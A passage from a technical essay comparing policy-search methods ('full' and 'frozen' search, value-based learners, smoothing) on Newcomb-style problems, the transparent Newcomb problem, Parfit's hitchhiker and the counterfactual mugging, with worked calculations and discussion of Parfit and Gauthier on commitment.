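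The gap in this example exists only because the predictor leaves the box empty at exactly 1/2. If it filled the box there too, p = 1/2 would be the best policy and would earn 12.5. Farina and Perdomo recount a forecasting problem in which the favourable response includes the boundary. A forecaster announces a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the number is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and the penalty is the squared error. Announcing 1/2 is optimal, but a forecaster that retrains on the latest outcomes alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Frozen search on Newcomb's problem doesn't cycle, because always two-boxing remains the best response to the empty box it produces.

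Nozick prevented this kind of exploitation by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty if the participant randomizes. Neal considers this an unmotivated restriction on how people may choose. The stipulation makes always one-boxing the best policy again, with an expected reward of 10, but local search cannot find that policy. The box is empty for every p below 1, so any search that starts from a mixture moves to two-boxing in one update.

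The grid search in the infra-Bayesian experiment would avoid these traps because it evaluates each policy separately. With candidates 0.01 apart, it would choose p = 0.51 and earn 12.45 against the hard threshold. But for a policy with many parameters, the number of grid points quickly becomes unmanageable.

### Smoothing the jump

A planner that has to search locally can replace the jump in its model of the predictor with a smooth, steep curve, such as the logistic one above. *Dimensional Peeking for Low-Variance Gradients in Zeroth-Order Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (2026) cautions that the error this introduces is hard to predict and control. Here the smooth curve moves the best policy from just above 0.5 to 0.682, which would earn 11.59 against the real threshold.

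Some predictors estimate the action probabilities from samples, which smooths their response. If a predictor draws 39 actions and predicts the majority action, its response has about the same slope at p = 1/2 as the logistic curve, and more draws make it steeper.

The planner can also perturb the parameters. Before each trial, it draws p from a normal distribution with mean m and a small standard deviation, and the predictor reads the value drawn. Even if m is below 1/2, some draws exceed 1/2, and the box is full in those trials. The average reward then changes smoothly with m, so the planner can search over m. *Variational Optimization* (2012) presents this as a general technique for objectives without a usable gradient. The average never exceeds the maximum of the original objective, so increasing the average raises a lower bound on that maximum.

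The standard deviation determines which starting points work and how good the final policy is. The last column assumes that the planner turns the noise off at the end and uses p = m:

| Standard deviation | Search succeeds from above | Search settles at | Reward without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.296 | 0.704 | 11.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 11.91 |
| 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.554 | 12.23 |

With more noise, the search works from more starting points but stays further from the threshold. A planner could begin with a large standard deviation and reduce it gradually, although reducing the smoothing makes the estimated gradient much noisier, according to *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025).

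Expectation-maximization can use the same idea. *Adaptive Baseline Enhances EM-Based Policy Search* describes a version that samples whole parameter settings, weights each by its return and fits a new distribution to the weighted samples. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and m = 0.4, the first round raises m to 0.442, whereas m would fall to zero in a search without noise. The method accounts for the predictor's response without needing a formula for it.

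The planner has to estimate the slope from the rewards. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares this with averaging the exact slopes at the sampled points, using a step function much like the threshold predictor. The exact slope of a step is zero at practically every sample, so the average does not include the jump. In Newcomb's problem with m = 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, every sampled slope is −5, so the estimate has no variance and looks reliable, but the true slope of the average reward is about +19.

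Making the predictor continuous doesn't solve this if its response is very steep. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) uses a steep logistic curve to show that small samples often miss the rare points where the slope is enormous. If the predictor's formula used 1,000 instead of 20, nearly half of all 20-sample batches would contain only negative slopes. The paper's method checks whether the rewards vary more than the sampled slopes can explain, and if so, uses the estimate based on rewards. The paper also reports that this kind of error mattered little on standard robot-control tasks, where weighting the two estimates by their variance was enough.

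All of this requires the predictor to read the p drawn for each trial. If it reads only m and fills the box whenever m is above 1/2, the jump returns at m = 1/2, and a search that starts below 1/2 goes to two-boxing no matter how much noise the planner adds.

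## Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

When the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses, full search learns to take one box if it sees the large prize and both boxes if it doesn't. With prizes of 10 and 5, this policy earns 10. Frozen search and value-based learners take both boxes in either case, so they almost never see the large prize and earn 5. These results assume that the prediction depends only on what the agent would do on seeing the large prize. If it also depends on what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, full search can fail too.

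### What the predictor forecasts

Versions of the problem with transparent boxes date back at least to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). The usual prediction rule is the one in Drescher's version, where the predictor predicts only how the agent would react to seeing the large prize. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) use this rule.

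*Riches and Rationality* describes a looser rule, in which the contents depend on whether the predictor expects the player to take one box or both, whatever the player sees. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains why no predictor can follow this rule for every agent. Some agents would take both boxes if they saw the large prize and one box if they didn't, so the prediction would be wrong whether or not the predictor put the prize in.

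From here on, "full" and "empty" describe the box that may hold the large prize. Let x be the probability of one-boxing on seeing it full and y the probability of one-boxing on seeing it empty. The looser rule might mean only that the box is full as often as the agent one-boxes. If f is the probability of a full box, then f = xf + y(1 − f), which gives f = y / (1 − x + y). The expected reward is 5 + 5f, as in the standard problem. For Arbital's contrary agent, with x = 0 and y = 1, this rule fills the box half the time and every forecast is wrong. For an agent with x = 1 and y = 0, the formula gives 0/0, because the forecast would be correct whether the box was full or empty.

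*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* compares predictors by which situations they simulate. A predictor that simulates only the agent's reaction to a full box fills it with probability x, which is the usual rule. A predictor that simulates only the reaction to an empty box fills it with probability y. A predictor that simulates both reactions needs a default for agents that react differently in the two situations. If the default is an empty box, it fills the box with probability xy. With prizes of 10 and 5, the four policies that never randomize earn the following:

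| Policy | Filled with probability x | Filled with probability y | Filled with probability xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One-box only if full | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| One-box only if empty | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Always two-box | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent earns 15 if it would leave the small prize when the other box is empty but takes both boxes when that box is full. A predictor that reads only y always fills the box for this agent. Full search finds this policy from any starting mixture, because lowering x and raising y both increase the expected reward everywhere. Frozen search sets y to zero in its first round, because one-boxing with an empty box earns nothing, and the resulting policy earns 5 from then on.

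Arbital also describes a trick that works only if the predictor foresees the act itself. The agent resolves to one-box at the end of the day if and only if the stock market has risen. If it sees a full box in the morning, it can infer that the market will rise and buy options accordingly. A predictor that reads the policy knows x but not the later draw, so the agent cannot infer from the box's contents which action it will draw.

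### Full search under the usual rule

If the predictor fills the box with probability x, the agent sees a full box that often and then earns 10 by one-boxing or 15 by two-boxing. The rest of the time it earns 5 if it takes both boxes and nothing if it takes one. The expected reward is

J(x, y) = x[10x + 15(1 − x)] + 5(1 − x)(1 − y) = 15x − 5x² + 5(1 − x)(1 − y)

Raising y never helps. It only makes the agent give up the small prize more often when the box is empty, and the predictor does not look at y. The E-step gives no weight to one-boxing with an empty box, so the M-step sets y to zero in the first round. With y = 0, the expected reward simplifies to

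J(x, 0) = 10 − 5(1 − x)²

which rises all the way to x = 1. Full search therefore approaches a policy that one-boxes if and only if the box is full.

One round from x = 0.5 and y = 0 shows how the update works. The expected reward there is 8.75, and the E-step produces these weights:

| Box and action | Probability | Reward | E-step weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, one-boxing | 1/4 | 10 | 2/7 |
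| Full, two-boxing | 1/4 | 15 | 3/7 |
| Empty, two-boxing | 1/2 | 5 | 2/7 |

The parameter x governs the prediction in every trial, and it governs the action only when the box is full. The M-step counts both uses. The prediction contributes a weight of 1 in total, of which 5/7 is on a full box. The actions taken with a full box contribute 5/7, of which 2/7 is on one-boxing. The new x is the favourable share of all this weight:

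new x = (5/7 + 2/7) / (1 + 5/7) = 7/12 ≈ 0.583

The standard problem happens to give the same first step from an even mixture. After that, the transparent search falls behind. For any x, with y = 0, the change in one round is

new x − x = 2x(1 − x)² / (1 + 5x − 2x²)

Near x = 1, each round increases x by about half the square of the remaining gap, so a gap of 0.1 shrinks by only about 0.005. The search takes about 200 rounds to bring x above 0.99, compared with 16 for p in the standard problem.

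This is because the slope of the expected reward, 10(1 − x), approaches 0 as x approaches 1. Filling the box in one more trial raises the agent's earnings in that trial from 5 to about 10. But an agent with x near 1 sees a full box in almost every trial, so raising x enough to fill one more box also makes it give up the small prize in about one more trial, and the gain and the loss nearly cancel. The delay has little effect on earnings, however. After ten rounds x is only 0.847, but the policy already earns 9.88, slightly more than the standard search earns at that stage.

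### Other prizes and imperfect predictors

The exact cancellation depends on the particular prizes. With a large prize L, a small prize S, and y = 0, the expected reward is S + Lx − Sx², and its slope is L − 2Sx. The best x is the smaller of 1 and L / (2S), and these are equal when the prizes are 10 and 5. With the traditional prizes of 1,000,000 and 1,000 dollars, the slope at x = 1 is still 998,000 dollars, and each round of the search roughly halves the distance to 1.

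If the large prize is less than twice the small one, the best policy sometimes takes both boxes even when the large-prize box is full. With prizes of 8 and 5, the best x is 0.8. The agent then sees a full large-prize box in 80% of trials and takes both boxes in a fifth of those trials. It earns 8.2 on average, compared with 8 for x = 1. Full search converges to 0.8, and near that point the distance between x and 0.8 shrinks by about a tenth in each round.

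Some one-boxing is worthwhile even when the "large" prize is smaller than the other one. If the "large" prize is 4 and the other is 5, an agent in the standard problem should always two-box and earn 5. In the transparent problem its best x is 0.4, which earns 5.8. An agent with x = 0 never sees a full box, so one-boxing slightly more often barely reduces its earnings, and it makes the predictor fill the box now and then.

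Suppose the predictor is unreliable, with the same accuracy α for every policy, as in the earlier calculations. With prizes of 10 and 5, one-boxing only when the box is full earns 5 + 5α, and always two-boxing earns 15 − 10α. The first policy is better when α is above 2/3, whereas one-boxing in the standard problem requires an accuracy above 3/4. The threshold is lower here because an agent that sees the box wrongly left empty can still collect the small prize. Errors also make the best x slightly less than 1. At 90% accuracy it is about 0.94, though this earns only 0.02 more than x = 1.

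### What it is worth to see the boxes

A policy with x = y does not depend on what the agent sees. For such a policy, the formula for J gives 5 + 5x, which is the expected reward in the standard problem. So under the usual rule, the best policy for the transparent problem is never worse than the best policy for the standard one, and it is better when the prizes are 8 and 5.

Evidential decision theory does worse when the boxes are transparent. An agent that follows it one-boxes in the standard problem but two-boxes here, so with prizes of 10 and 5 its reward falls from 10 to 5. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent would pay for a blindfold. They count this against the theory because an agent should not expect to be harmed by information it is free to ignore. Under their own proposal, functional decision theory, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision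 procedure wherever that procedure is running, including inside the predictor. This agent one-boxes when it sees a full box, as full search does with these prizes.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* explores ways the older theories could reach the same policy. In one, the agent puts 1,001 dollars in escrow before seeing the boxes and can recover it only by one-boxing, so taking the extra 1,000 dollars would leave the agent a dollar worse off. The post leaves open whether evidential decision theory, applied stage by stage, would recommend the deposit.

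Its other suggestion is that the agent may be inside the predictor's simulation, an argument familiar from the standard problem. Seeing a full box does not rule this out, because the simulated agent sees one too. Suppose the real agent one-boxes if and only if the box is full, and the prizes are the traditional ones. If the agent is simulated, one-boxing gains the real agent 999,000 dollars, since the real agent would otherwise find an empty box and take the 1,000. If the agent is real, one-boxing loses 1,000 dollars. Causal reasoning therefore favors one-boxing if the probability of being the simulation exceeds one in a thousand.

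With prizes of 10 and 5, the same reasoning gives a tie. At x = 1, the agent expects to be in the simulation as often as in reality, and one-boxing gains 5 in the simulation and loses 5 in reality. This tie is how the vanishing slope appears in causal reasoning.

### Frozen search

Frozen search fits x only to the actions taken when the box is full. The one-boxing share of their weight is

new x = 10x² / (15x − 5x²) = 2x / (3 − x)

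Each round multiplies the odds of one-boxing by 2/3, the ratio of the two rewards available when the box is full. As in full search, y falls to zero in the first round. Starting from x = 0.5 and y = 0, the two searches compare as follows:

| Round | x, full search | Expected reward | x, frozen search | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 8.75 | 0.500 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 9.13 | 0.400 | 8.20 |
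| 2 | 0.646 | 9.37 | 0.308 | 7.60 |
| 3 | 0.694 | 9.53 | 0.229 | 7.02 |
| 10 | 0.847 | 9.88 | 0.017 | 5.17 |

Frozen search ends at x = 0 and y = 0, where the box is always empty and the agent earns 5. As in the standard problem, each round would raise the expected reward if the predictor did not react. In the first round, the expected reward would rise from 8.75 to 9.00 if the box were still full half the time, but it actually falls to 8.20.

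In the standard problem, the values of the actions go out of date when the policy changes, because each is an average over full and empty boxes. With both boxes transparent, the values are the same under every policy, and when the box is full, two-boxing pays 15 and one-boxing pays 10. Frozen search is wrong only about how often the agent will see each situation.

For the same reason, the decline starts more slowly than in the standard problem but does not speed up. In the standard problem the odds fall faster as the box empties, whereas here the ratio stays at 2/3. With the traditional prizes the ratio is 1,000/1,001, and frozen search takes about 4,600 rounds to bring x from 0.5 to 0.01, compared with 688 in the standard problem.

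Like frozen search, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend two-boxing when the box is full, so frozen search has more philosophical support here than in the standard problem. Parfit's hitchhiker is a sharper test of whether an agent should still carry out the one-boxing policy once it sees the money.

### Value-based learners

The framework of Bell and colleagues can represent the transparent problem if "full" and "empty" are two states and the chance of starting a trial in each depends on the policy. A learner then keeps four estimates, one for each action in each state. The true value of one-boxing is 10 in the full state and 0 in the empty state, and two-boxing is worth 5 more in both. If trials follow one another, the difference is still 5, because the next prediction depends on the policy and not on the action just taken, so later rewards add the same amount to both actions.

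If the policy converges and the estimates are accurate in the limit, the learner ends up two-boxing when it sees a full box. The theorem on ratifiable policies implies this if the learner sees infinitely many full boxes, but the theorem applies only to states visited infinitely often, and a learner that two-boxes may see few full boxes. If it sees only finitely many, x must have shrunk to zero, because the predictor fills the box with probability x and would keep filling it if x stayed above zero. So the learner ends up two-boxing with a full box in this case too. It also two-boxes with an empty box, which it sees in nearly every trial, and so earns 5.

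The full state becomes rare for an epsilon-greedy learner with a 1% exploration rate. Once the learner prefers two-boxing, x and y are both 0.01. It sees a full box in one trial in 100, and it both sees a full box and one-boxes in one trial in 10,000. Its average reward is 5.05.

In the standard problem, a learner of this type could keep one-boxing in most trials because its average for two-boxing combined rewards from full and empty boxes. With transparent boxes, it records those rewards separately. If a learner that usually one-boxes tries two-boxing with a full box, it receives 15, and later low rewards from empty boxes don't reduce its estimate for two-boxing with a full one. It switches to two-boxing permanently, and its reward falls by about half.

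Here the learner keeps the better policy only if it doesn't explore. If it one-boxes the first time it sees a full box and never tries taking both, it keeps earning 10.

### A predictor that checks both situations

Now suppose that the predictor simulates one reaction to a full box and one to an empty box, and fills the box only if both simulated agents one-box. The box is full with probability xy, and the expected reward is

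J(x, y) = xy(15 − 5x) + 5(1 − xy)(1 − y)

Always one-boxing earns 10. One-boxing only when the box is full is the best policy under the usual rule, but it now earns 5 because the predictor sees that the agent would take the small prize if the box were empty.

Full search includes the predictor's response here too, but it does not always find the better policy. From x = y = 0.1 it goes the wrong way:

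| Round | x | y | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.061 | 4.77 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.038 | 4.86 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.024 | 4.91 |
| 5 | 0.146 | 0.009 | 4.97 |

Readers can check the first update of y by hand. The predictor uses y once in every trial, and the agent uses it again whenever the box is empty. Before scaling, these uses have a total weight of 4.600 + 4.455 = 9.055. One-boxing gets a weight of 0.145 from trials with a full box and 0.405 from trials in which only the simulated reaction to a full box was two-boxing, for a total of 0.550. The new y is therefore 0.550 / 9.055, or 0.061. The real agent's own one-boxing with an empty box adds nothing because it never earns a reward.

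The search ends with y = 0 and x at about 0.15. The remaining 0.15 has no effect, since the agent never sees a full box again. The expected reward rises in every round, as guaranteed for full search, but it approaches 5 instead of 10.

The slope in each direction shows what the search is up against:

slope in x = y(10 − 10x + 5y)

slope in y = 10xy − 5(1 − x)²

At the starting point these are +0.95 and −3.95. Raising y by 0.01 makes the agent give up the small prize in almost 1% of trials, which lowers the expected payoff by about 0.05. It also fills the box in another 0.1% of trials, each worth 10 more than a trial with an empty box, which raises the expected payoff by 0.01. This gain is small because a higher y fills the box only when the simulated reaction to a full box is also one-boxing, and x is still low. As y falls, the incentive to raise x disappears.

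Committing to one-box when the box is empty loses no reward once the agent is certain to one-box in both situations, because it then never sees an empty box. But the search has to reach that policy through others under which the agent often sees an empty box and gets nothing. At y = 0, the slope of the expected reward in y is −5(1 − x)², so a small increase in y lowers the expected reward whenever x < 1. Even at x = 1, where the slope is zero, raising y from 0 to 0.1 increases the expected reward only from 5 to 5.05.

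Starting the search at higher values of x and y can avoid the problem. From x = y = 0.3, y falls for three rounds to about 0.23 while x climbs above 0.5, and then both rise toward 1. From x = y = 0.2, the search still ends at an expected reward of 5. The obstacle also remains if the policy is forced to treat both situations alike. With x = y = p, the expected reward is 5 − 5p + 10p², which falls from 5 at p = 0 until p reaches 0.25 and returns to 5 only at p = 0.5.

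The outcome also depends on the prizes. With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, raising y at x = y = 0.1 gains about a hundred times what it loses, and full search goes to one-boxing. It may then fail to reach one-boxing only if the starting probabilities are around one in a thousand or less.

Under this rule, frozen search fails from every mixed starting point because it sets y to zero in the first round, so the box is empty from then on. A planner that compared the four deterministic policies would immediately find the one that earns 10, since it would not have to pass through the mixtures in between.

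## Parfit's hitchhiker and the counterfactual mugging

In both problems, someone asks an agent for money when paying can no longer benefit the agent. With the usual amounts, full search learns to pay in both and frozen search learns to refuse. The hitchhiker's payoffs differ from those of the transparent Newcomb problem only by a constant. Paying is harder to accept in the mugging, because an agent who pays ends up poorer than if the predictor had never appeared.

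### The two stories

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a traveller whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The traveller promises the only other driver nearby, a stranger, a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. But the traveller cannot lie convincingly and never knowingly acts against self-interest. Paying would be a pure loss once the traveller was home, so the traveller knows the promise is empty. The stranger sees this and drives on. Deciding to keep the promise would be profitable, but Parfit says the traveller cannot do so, because people cannot decide to do what they know they will not do.

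In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares set the payment at $1,000 and treat being left to die as equivalent to losing $1,000,000. Their driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the traveller should not pay once safe in the city.

The second problem comes from Nesov's blog post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent had no warning, so it couldn't make a binding commitment beforehand, and it will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all the parallel worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so the agent can't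 pay for the sake of copies who saw heads. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory refuse to pay, while updateless decision theory pays.

### The hitchhiker

Let x be the probability that the traveller pays after a rescue, and suppose the driver reads the policy and stops with probability x. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also describes the problem with two probabilities, one that the traveller pays and one that the driver expects it. If a rescue is worth L, the payment is c and being left behind counts as zero, the expected reward is

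J(x) = x(L − cx)

Raising x makes a rescue more likely, which increases the reward at a rate of L − cx. It also makes a rescued traveller pay more often, which lowers the reward at a rate of cx. The total slope is L − 2cx, as in the transparent problem with c as the small prize. Full search again approaches x = 1 if L is at least 2c and otherwise converges to L/(2c). Frozen search uses only the −cx term, so it converges to never paying, however much the rescue is worth.

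When L = 10 and c = 5, the E-step gives no weight to histories in which the driver leaves the traveller behind, because they earn nothing. All of the prediction's weight is therefore on a rescue, and paying gets a share x/(2 − x) of the action's weight. Frozen search uses that share as the new x. Full search averages that share with 1, so its new x is 1/(2 − x).

| Round | x, full search | Expected reward | x, frozen search | Expected reward |
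|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 3.75 | 0.500 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 4.44 | 0.333 | 2.78 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 4.69 | 0.200 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 4.80 | 0.111 | 1.05 |

The driver's errors matter little with the larger amounts. If the driver is 99% accurate, a traveller gains an average of $989,010 by always paying and $10,000 by never paying, compared with being left in the desert.

### The mugging and the added constant

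In the mugging, let x be the probability of paying on tails. Omega rewards the agent on heads with probability x, so the expected reward in dollars is

J(x) = ½ · 10,000x − ½ · 100x = 4,950x

The predictor term is +5,000 and the action part is −50. With both, the slope is +4,950. Without the predictor term it is −50.

Expectation-maximization uses rewards as weights, which cannot be negative, so the planner has to add a constant k of at least 100 to every outcome to offset the 100-dollar payment. Each history uses the policy once. On heads the predictor uses it to make its prediction, and on tails the agent uses it to decide whether to pay. Full search counts the uses in both kinds of history and multiplies the odds of paying by (k + 4,950)/k in each round. Frozen search counts only the agent's actions on tails and multiplies the odds by (k − 100)/k.

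| Constant k | Full search, factor | Rounds from 0.5 to above 0.99 | Frozen search, factor | Rounds from 0.5 to below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.495 | 12 | 0.99 | 458 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.005 | 931 | 0.9999 | about 46,000 |

The first factor is above 1 and the second is below 1 for every permitted k, so the constant changes the speed of each search but not its direction. A large constant slows both searches, as it did with the two levers. The constant doesn't affect gradient ascent on J itself, because the derivative of a constant is zero.

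The same effect explains why the search is faster on the hitchhiker problem than on the transparent problem. Once the agent always takes both boxes when the large prize is missing, the transparent problem with prizes of 10 and 5 is the hitchhiker problem with 5 added to every outcome. Starting from x = 0.001, one round of full search raises x to about 0.5 in the hitchhiker problem but only to about 0.003 in the transparent problem. From 0.5, the hitchhiker search takes 99 rounds to pass 0.99, about half as many as the transparent search.

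If Omega predicts by simulating the agent, the causal argument for one-boxing also supports paying. An agent told that the coin landed tails is equally likely to be the simulation, which Omega runs if the coin landed heads, or the real agent, whom Omega asks to pay if it landed tails. Paying gains 10,000 dollars in the first case and loses 100 dollars in the second, for an expected gain of 4,950 dollars.

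### Whether to carry out the policy

Parfit and the philosopher David Gauthier agree that the traveller would be better off as someone who pays, but they disagree about whether paying is rational once the traveller is home.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that keeping such a commitment is rational. In a story he adapts from Hume, two farmers would each do better by harvesting together. One has crops that ripen first and plans to retire to Florida after the harvest, so that farmer would only lose by returning the neighbour's help. The neighbour will help only in exchange for a sincere assurance of help in return. A farmer who believes that returning the help would be irrational cannot give that assurance, so both harvest alone. Gauthier blames this farmer's theory of rationality. He argues that if the aim of deliberating is to make one's life go well, a way of deliberating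 should get credit for both the actions it selects and those it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.

An opponent could say that the farmer should come to believe, irrationally but usefully, that returning the help is rational when it is not. Gauthier replies that rational people would then have to outwit their own rationality, and he sees no reason to accept a self-defeating account when another is available.

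In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit argues that it can be rational to acquire a useful disposition but irrational to act on it. In one example, a robber threatens to kill a parent's children unless the parent opens a safe. The parent takes a drug that causes brief insanity, which is rational because it makes threats useless. While insane, the parent burns some treasured manuscripts. The burning achieves nothing, because the robber already knows what the drug does. If it is always rational to act on an advantageous disposition, burning the manuscripts is rational too, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

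Parfit also denies that the benefits of believing a theory are evidence for it. Gauthier had once argued from the self-interest theory that we should adopt a revised theory on which keeping promises is rational. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with the objection to this argument. The two theories conflict, so the revised theory is false if the original is true. If the original is false, an argument that relies on it doesn't support the revised theory.

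Gauthier's 1994 account partly answers cases like the manuscripts, because it doesn't endorse every act that follows from a useful state of mind. Its test is whether keeping a commitment leaves the agent better off than making no commitment would have. The traveller passes this test, since being home and 1,000 dollars poorer is far better than being left in the desert. Carrying out a failed threat normally doesn't pass, because it leaves the person who made the threat worse off than if they had never made it.

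Parfit's reply to a closely related test concerns timing. Suppose someone on a desert island has become unable to give in to threats, and this once saved their life. As a rescue party lands, a neighbour with a bomb threatens to blow them both up unless given a coconut. The disposition has been good for this person overall, so the test still favours refusing to hand over the coconut and dying. Gauthier could instead require the disposition to be useful at the moment of acting. But trustworthiness is useful to the traveller in the desert and a disadvantage at home, so this change would also remove the argument for paying.

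The defender of paying has a better reply when a predictor is involved. Parfit says that an advantageous policy needs only the disposition, and that the costly acts are unwelcome side effects. But a driver who reads the policy responds to how likely the traveller is to pay. The number x is both the disposition the driver reads and the frequency of the act. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to distinguish their predictor, who responds only to what agents will do, from judges who reward a particular way of thinking. They add that a correct decision theory should recommend its own use, whereas by the standards of causal decision theory, its followers should stop using it before future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that such inconsistency over time is rational.

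This reply shows that a traveller with a fixed x cannot be rescued without making the payments, but not that x has to stay fixed. Parfit suggests that a trustworthy person would do best to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break a promise. As in Newcomb's problem, a program could do the same if it can still change x after the driver has read it.

### From the desert to the mugging

Two claims about commitment both support paying in Parfit's hitchhiker, but only the first supports paying in the counterfactual mugging. The first is that a commitment worth making in advance is worth keeping. The second is Gauthier's narrower claim that a commitment is worth keeping if it has left the agent better off than making none. Even if the agent had committed beforehand to pay Omega, keeping the commitment after tails would leave the agent 100 dollars worse off than never having made it.

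Gauthier had defended the first claim in earlier work and gave it up in 1994. A version of the harvest story shows why the choice is hard. A farmer who returns help will end up with 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5. An unconditional assurance of returning help is worth 6.4 on average, so the farmer has good reason to give it. But if the farmer is unlucky, keeping the assurance is worse than never having given it, and on Gauthier's test the farmer should break it. The neighbour can foresee this and will not help. Gauthier concedes that no account of rational deliberation can make an agent's reasons serve the agent's aim as judged from every point in time.

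Nesov's readers argue for the broader claim. If the coin had landed heads and Omega had explained that it was withholding 10,000 dollars because the agent would have refused to pay on tails, the agent would wish to have been someone who pays. Before the toss, heads is as likely as tails, and far more money is at stake on heads. The opponent can accept all of this and still say, as Parfit does of the traveller, that wishing to be someone who pays is no reason to pay.

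Two variations reduce the role of luck. In a symmetric version, Omega asks for 100 dollars whichever way the coin lands, then pays 10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays gains 9,900 dollars for certain, so the commitment passes Gauthier's test. In the other variation, the agent meets Omega often. Gauthier allows an agent to keep a losing commitment if it belongs to a policy that leaves the agent better off as a whole, so this agent could pay on tails. Nesov rules this out by making the offer unique.

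Yudkowsky and Soares hold that leaving the visible 1,000 dollars in the transparent Newcomb problem is exactly equivalent to paying the driver. They suggest that some philosophers judge the two differently because one story draws attention to the money and the other to dying in the desert, or because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. Gauthier's test also treats the two alike for an agent who resolved beforehand to leave the money, since a million dollars is better than the 1,000 the agent would otherwise have found. But an agent without such a resolution has no commitment to keep, so the test gives no reason to leave the money. Parfit's view is that it is rational to become someone who leaves the money, even though leaving it is irrational.

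### What the rewards can settle

Full search finds the policy with the highest expected reward, and Parfit and Gauthier don't disagree about which policy that is. Parfit holds that, by the standard of self-interest, people should acquire the most advantageous dispositions they can. Someone can therefore accept the slope of +4,950 and still say that paying Omega is irrational, or accept the slope of −50 and still say that an agent should be disposed to pay.

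Whether payers do better than refusers depends on which people are compared. Sjölander complains that writers often say one decision theory outperforms another without defining performance. Among all stranded travellers, those who always pay do far better than those who never do, but among travellers who reach the city, those who pay have 999,000 dollars and those who refuse have 1,000,000. Similarly, payers do better among everyone for whom Omega tosses a coin, while refusers do better among those whom Omega asks for money.

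The search must also start from some set of possible situations, and it cannot choose that set itself. A reader of Nesov's post showed how much depends on it by inventing No-mega, who gives 10,000 dollars to agents who would refuse Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, the expected reward is

J(x) = (1 − q) · 4,950x + q · 10,000(1 − x)

Full search then learns to pay only if q is below about 0.33. One answer is that an agent facing Omega knows which predictor has turned up and can ignore No-mega. But an agent that uses this knowledge needs a reason not to use its knowledge of the coin as well. If it takes account of the coin landing tails, the expected reward is −100x, and full search refuses to pay.

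## Death in Damascus, a coordination game and rock-paper-scissors

Frozen search does as well as full search when swapping the action and the prediction leaves the payoff unchanged, because the two searches then take identical steps. Death in Damascus and a coordination game both have this symmetry. In Death in Damascus, both searches find the best policy. In the coordination game, both settle on the worse of two actions from some starting points. A version of rock-paper-scissors lacks the symmetry, and in that game full search finds a best policy while frozen search cycles.

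### When the two searches take the same steps

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by drawing an action from the agent's policy. Let u(a, m) be the payoff of action a when the forecast is m, with a constant added if any payoff is negative. Full search counts both uses of the policy, so the new probability of an action is proportional to

π(a) · Σ π(m) [u(a, m) + u(m, a)]

where the sum runs over the possible forecasts m. The first payoff in the brackets is for drawing a as the action, and the second is for drawing it as the forecast. Frozen search keeps only the first. If u(a, m) = u(m, a) for every pair, the two parts are equal, and dropping one makes no difference once the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. In gradient ascent, the predictor term then equals the action part, so the full slope is twice the frozen one and has the same sign.

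Newcomb's problem lacks this symmetry. With prizes of 10 and 5, one-boxing yields 0 when the forecast is two-boxing, while two-boxing yields 15 when the forecast is one-boxing. Replacing both payoffs with their average, 7.5, leaves the expected reward of every policy at 5 + 5p, because the two mismatches are equally likely under any policy. But one-boxing now yields more whatever the forecast, 10 rather than 7.5 when the forecast is one-boxing and 7.5 rather than 5 when it is two-boxing. Frozen search on this averaged table takes exactly the same steps as full search on the original, and the same is true for any payoff table averaged in this way.

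Symmetric payoffs also make the best policy ratifiable. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove that when team members share one policy and one payoff, and no small change to the policy raises the payoff, no member can gain by deviating alone, even by a large change. The proof resembles Taylor's. If a member could gain by switching to some action, shifting every member slightly toward it would raise the payoff, because a small enough shift would rarely change more than one member's action. When the payoffs are symmetric, a predictor that samples the policy acts like a second team member, so every local optimum of full search is ratifiable.

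Biologists call the frozen update the discrete replicator dynamic, in which a variant's share of a population grows in proportion to its average success. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) uses a theorem by Losert and Akin that this update converges to a single resting point from every start when the payoffs are positive and symmetric. Neither the theorem nor the symmetry guarantees that the resting point is the best policy.

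### Death in Damascus

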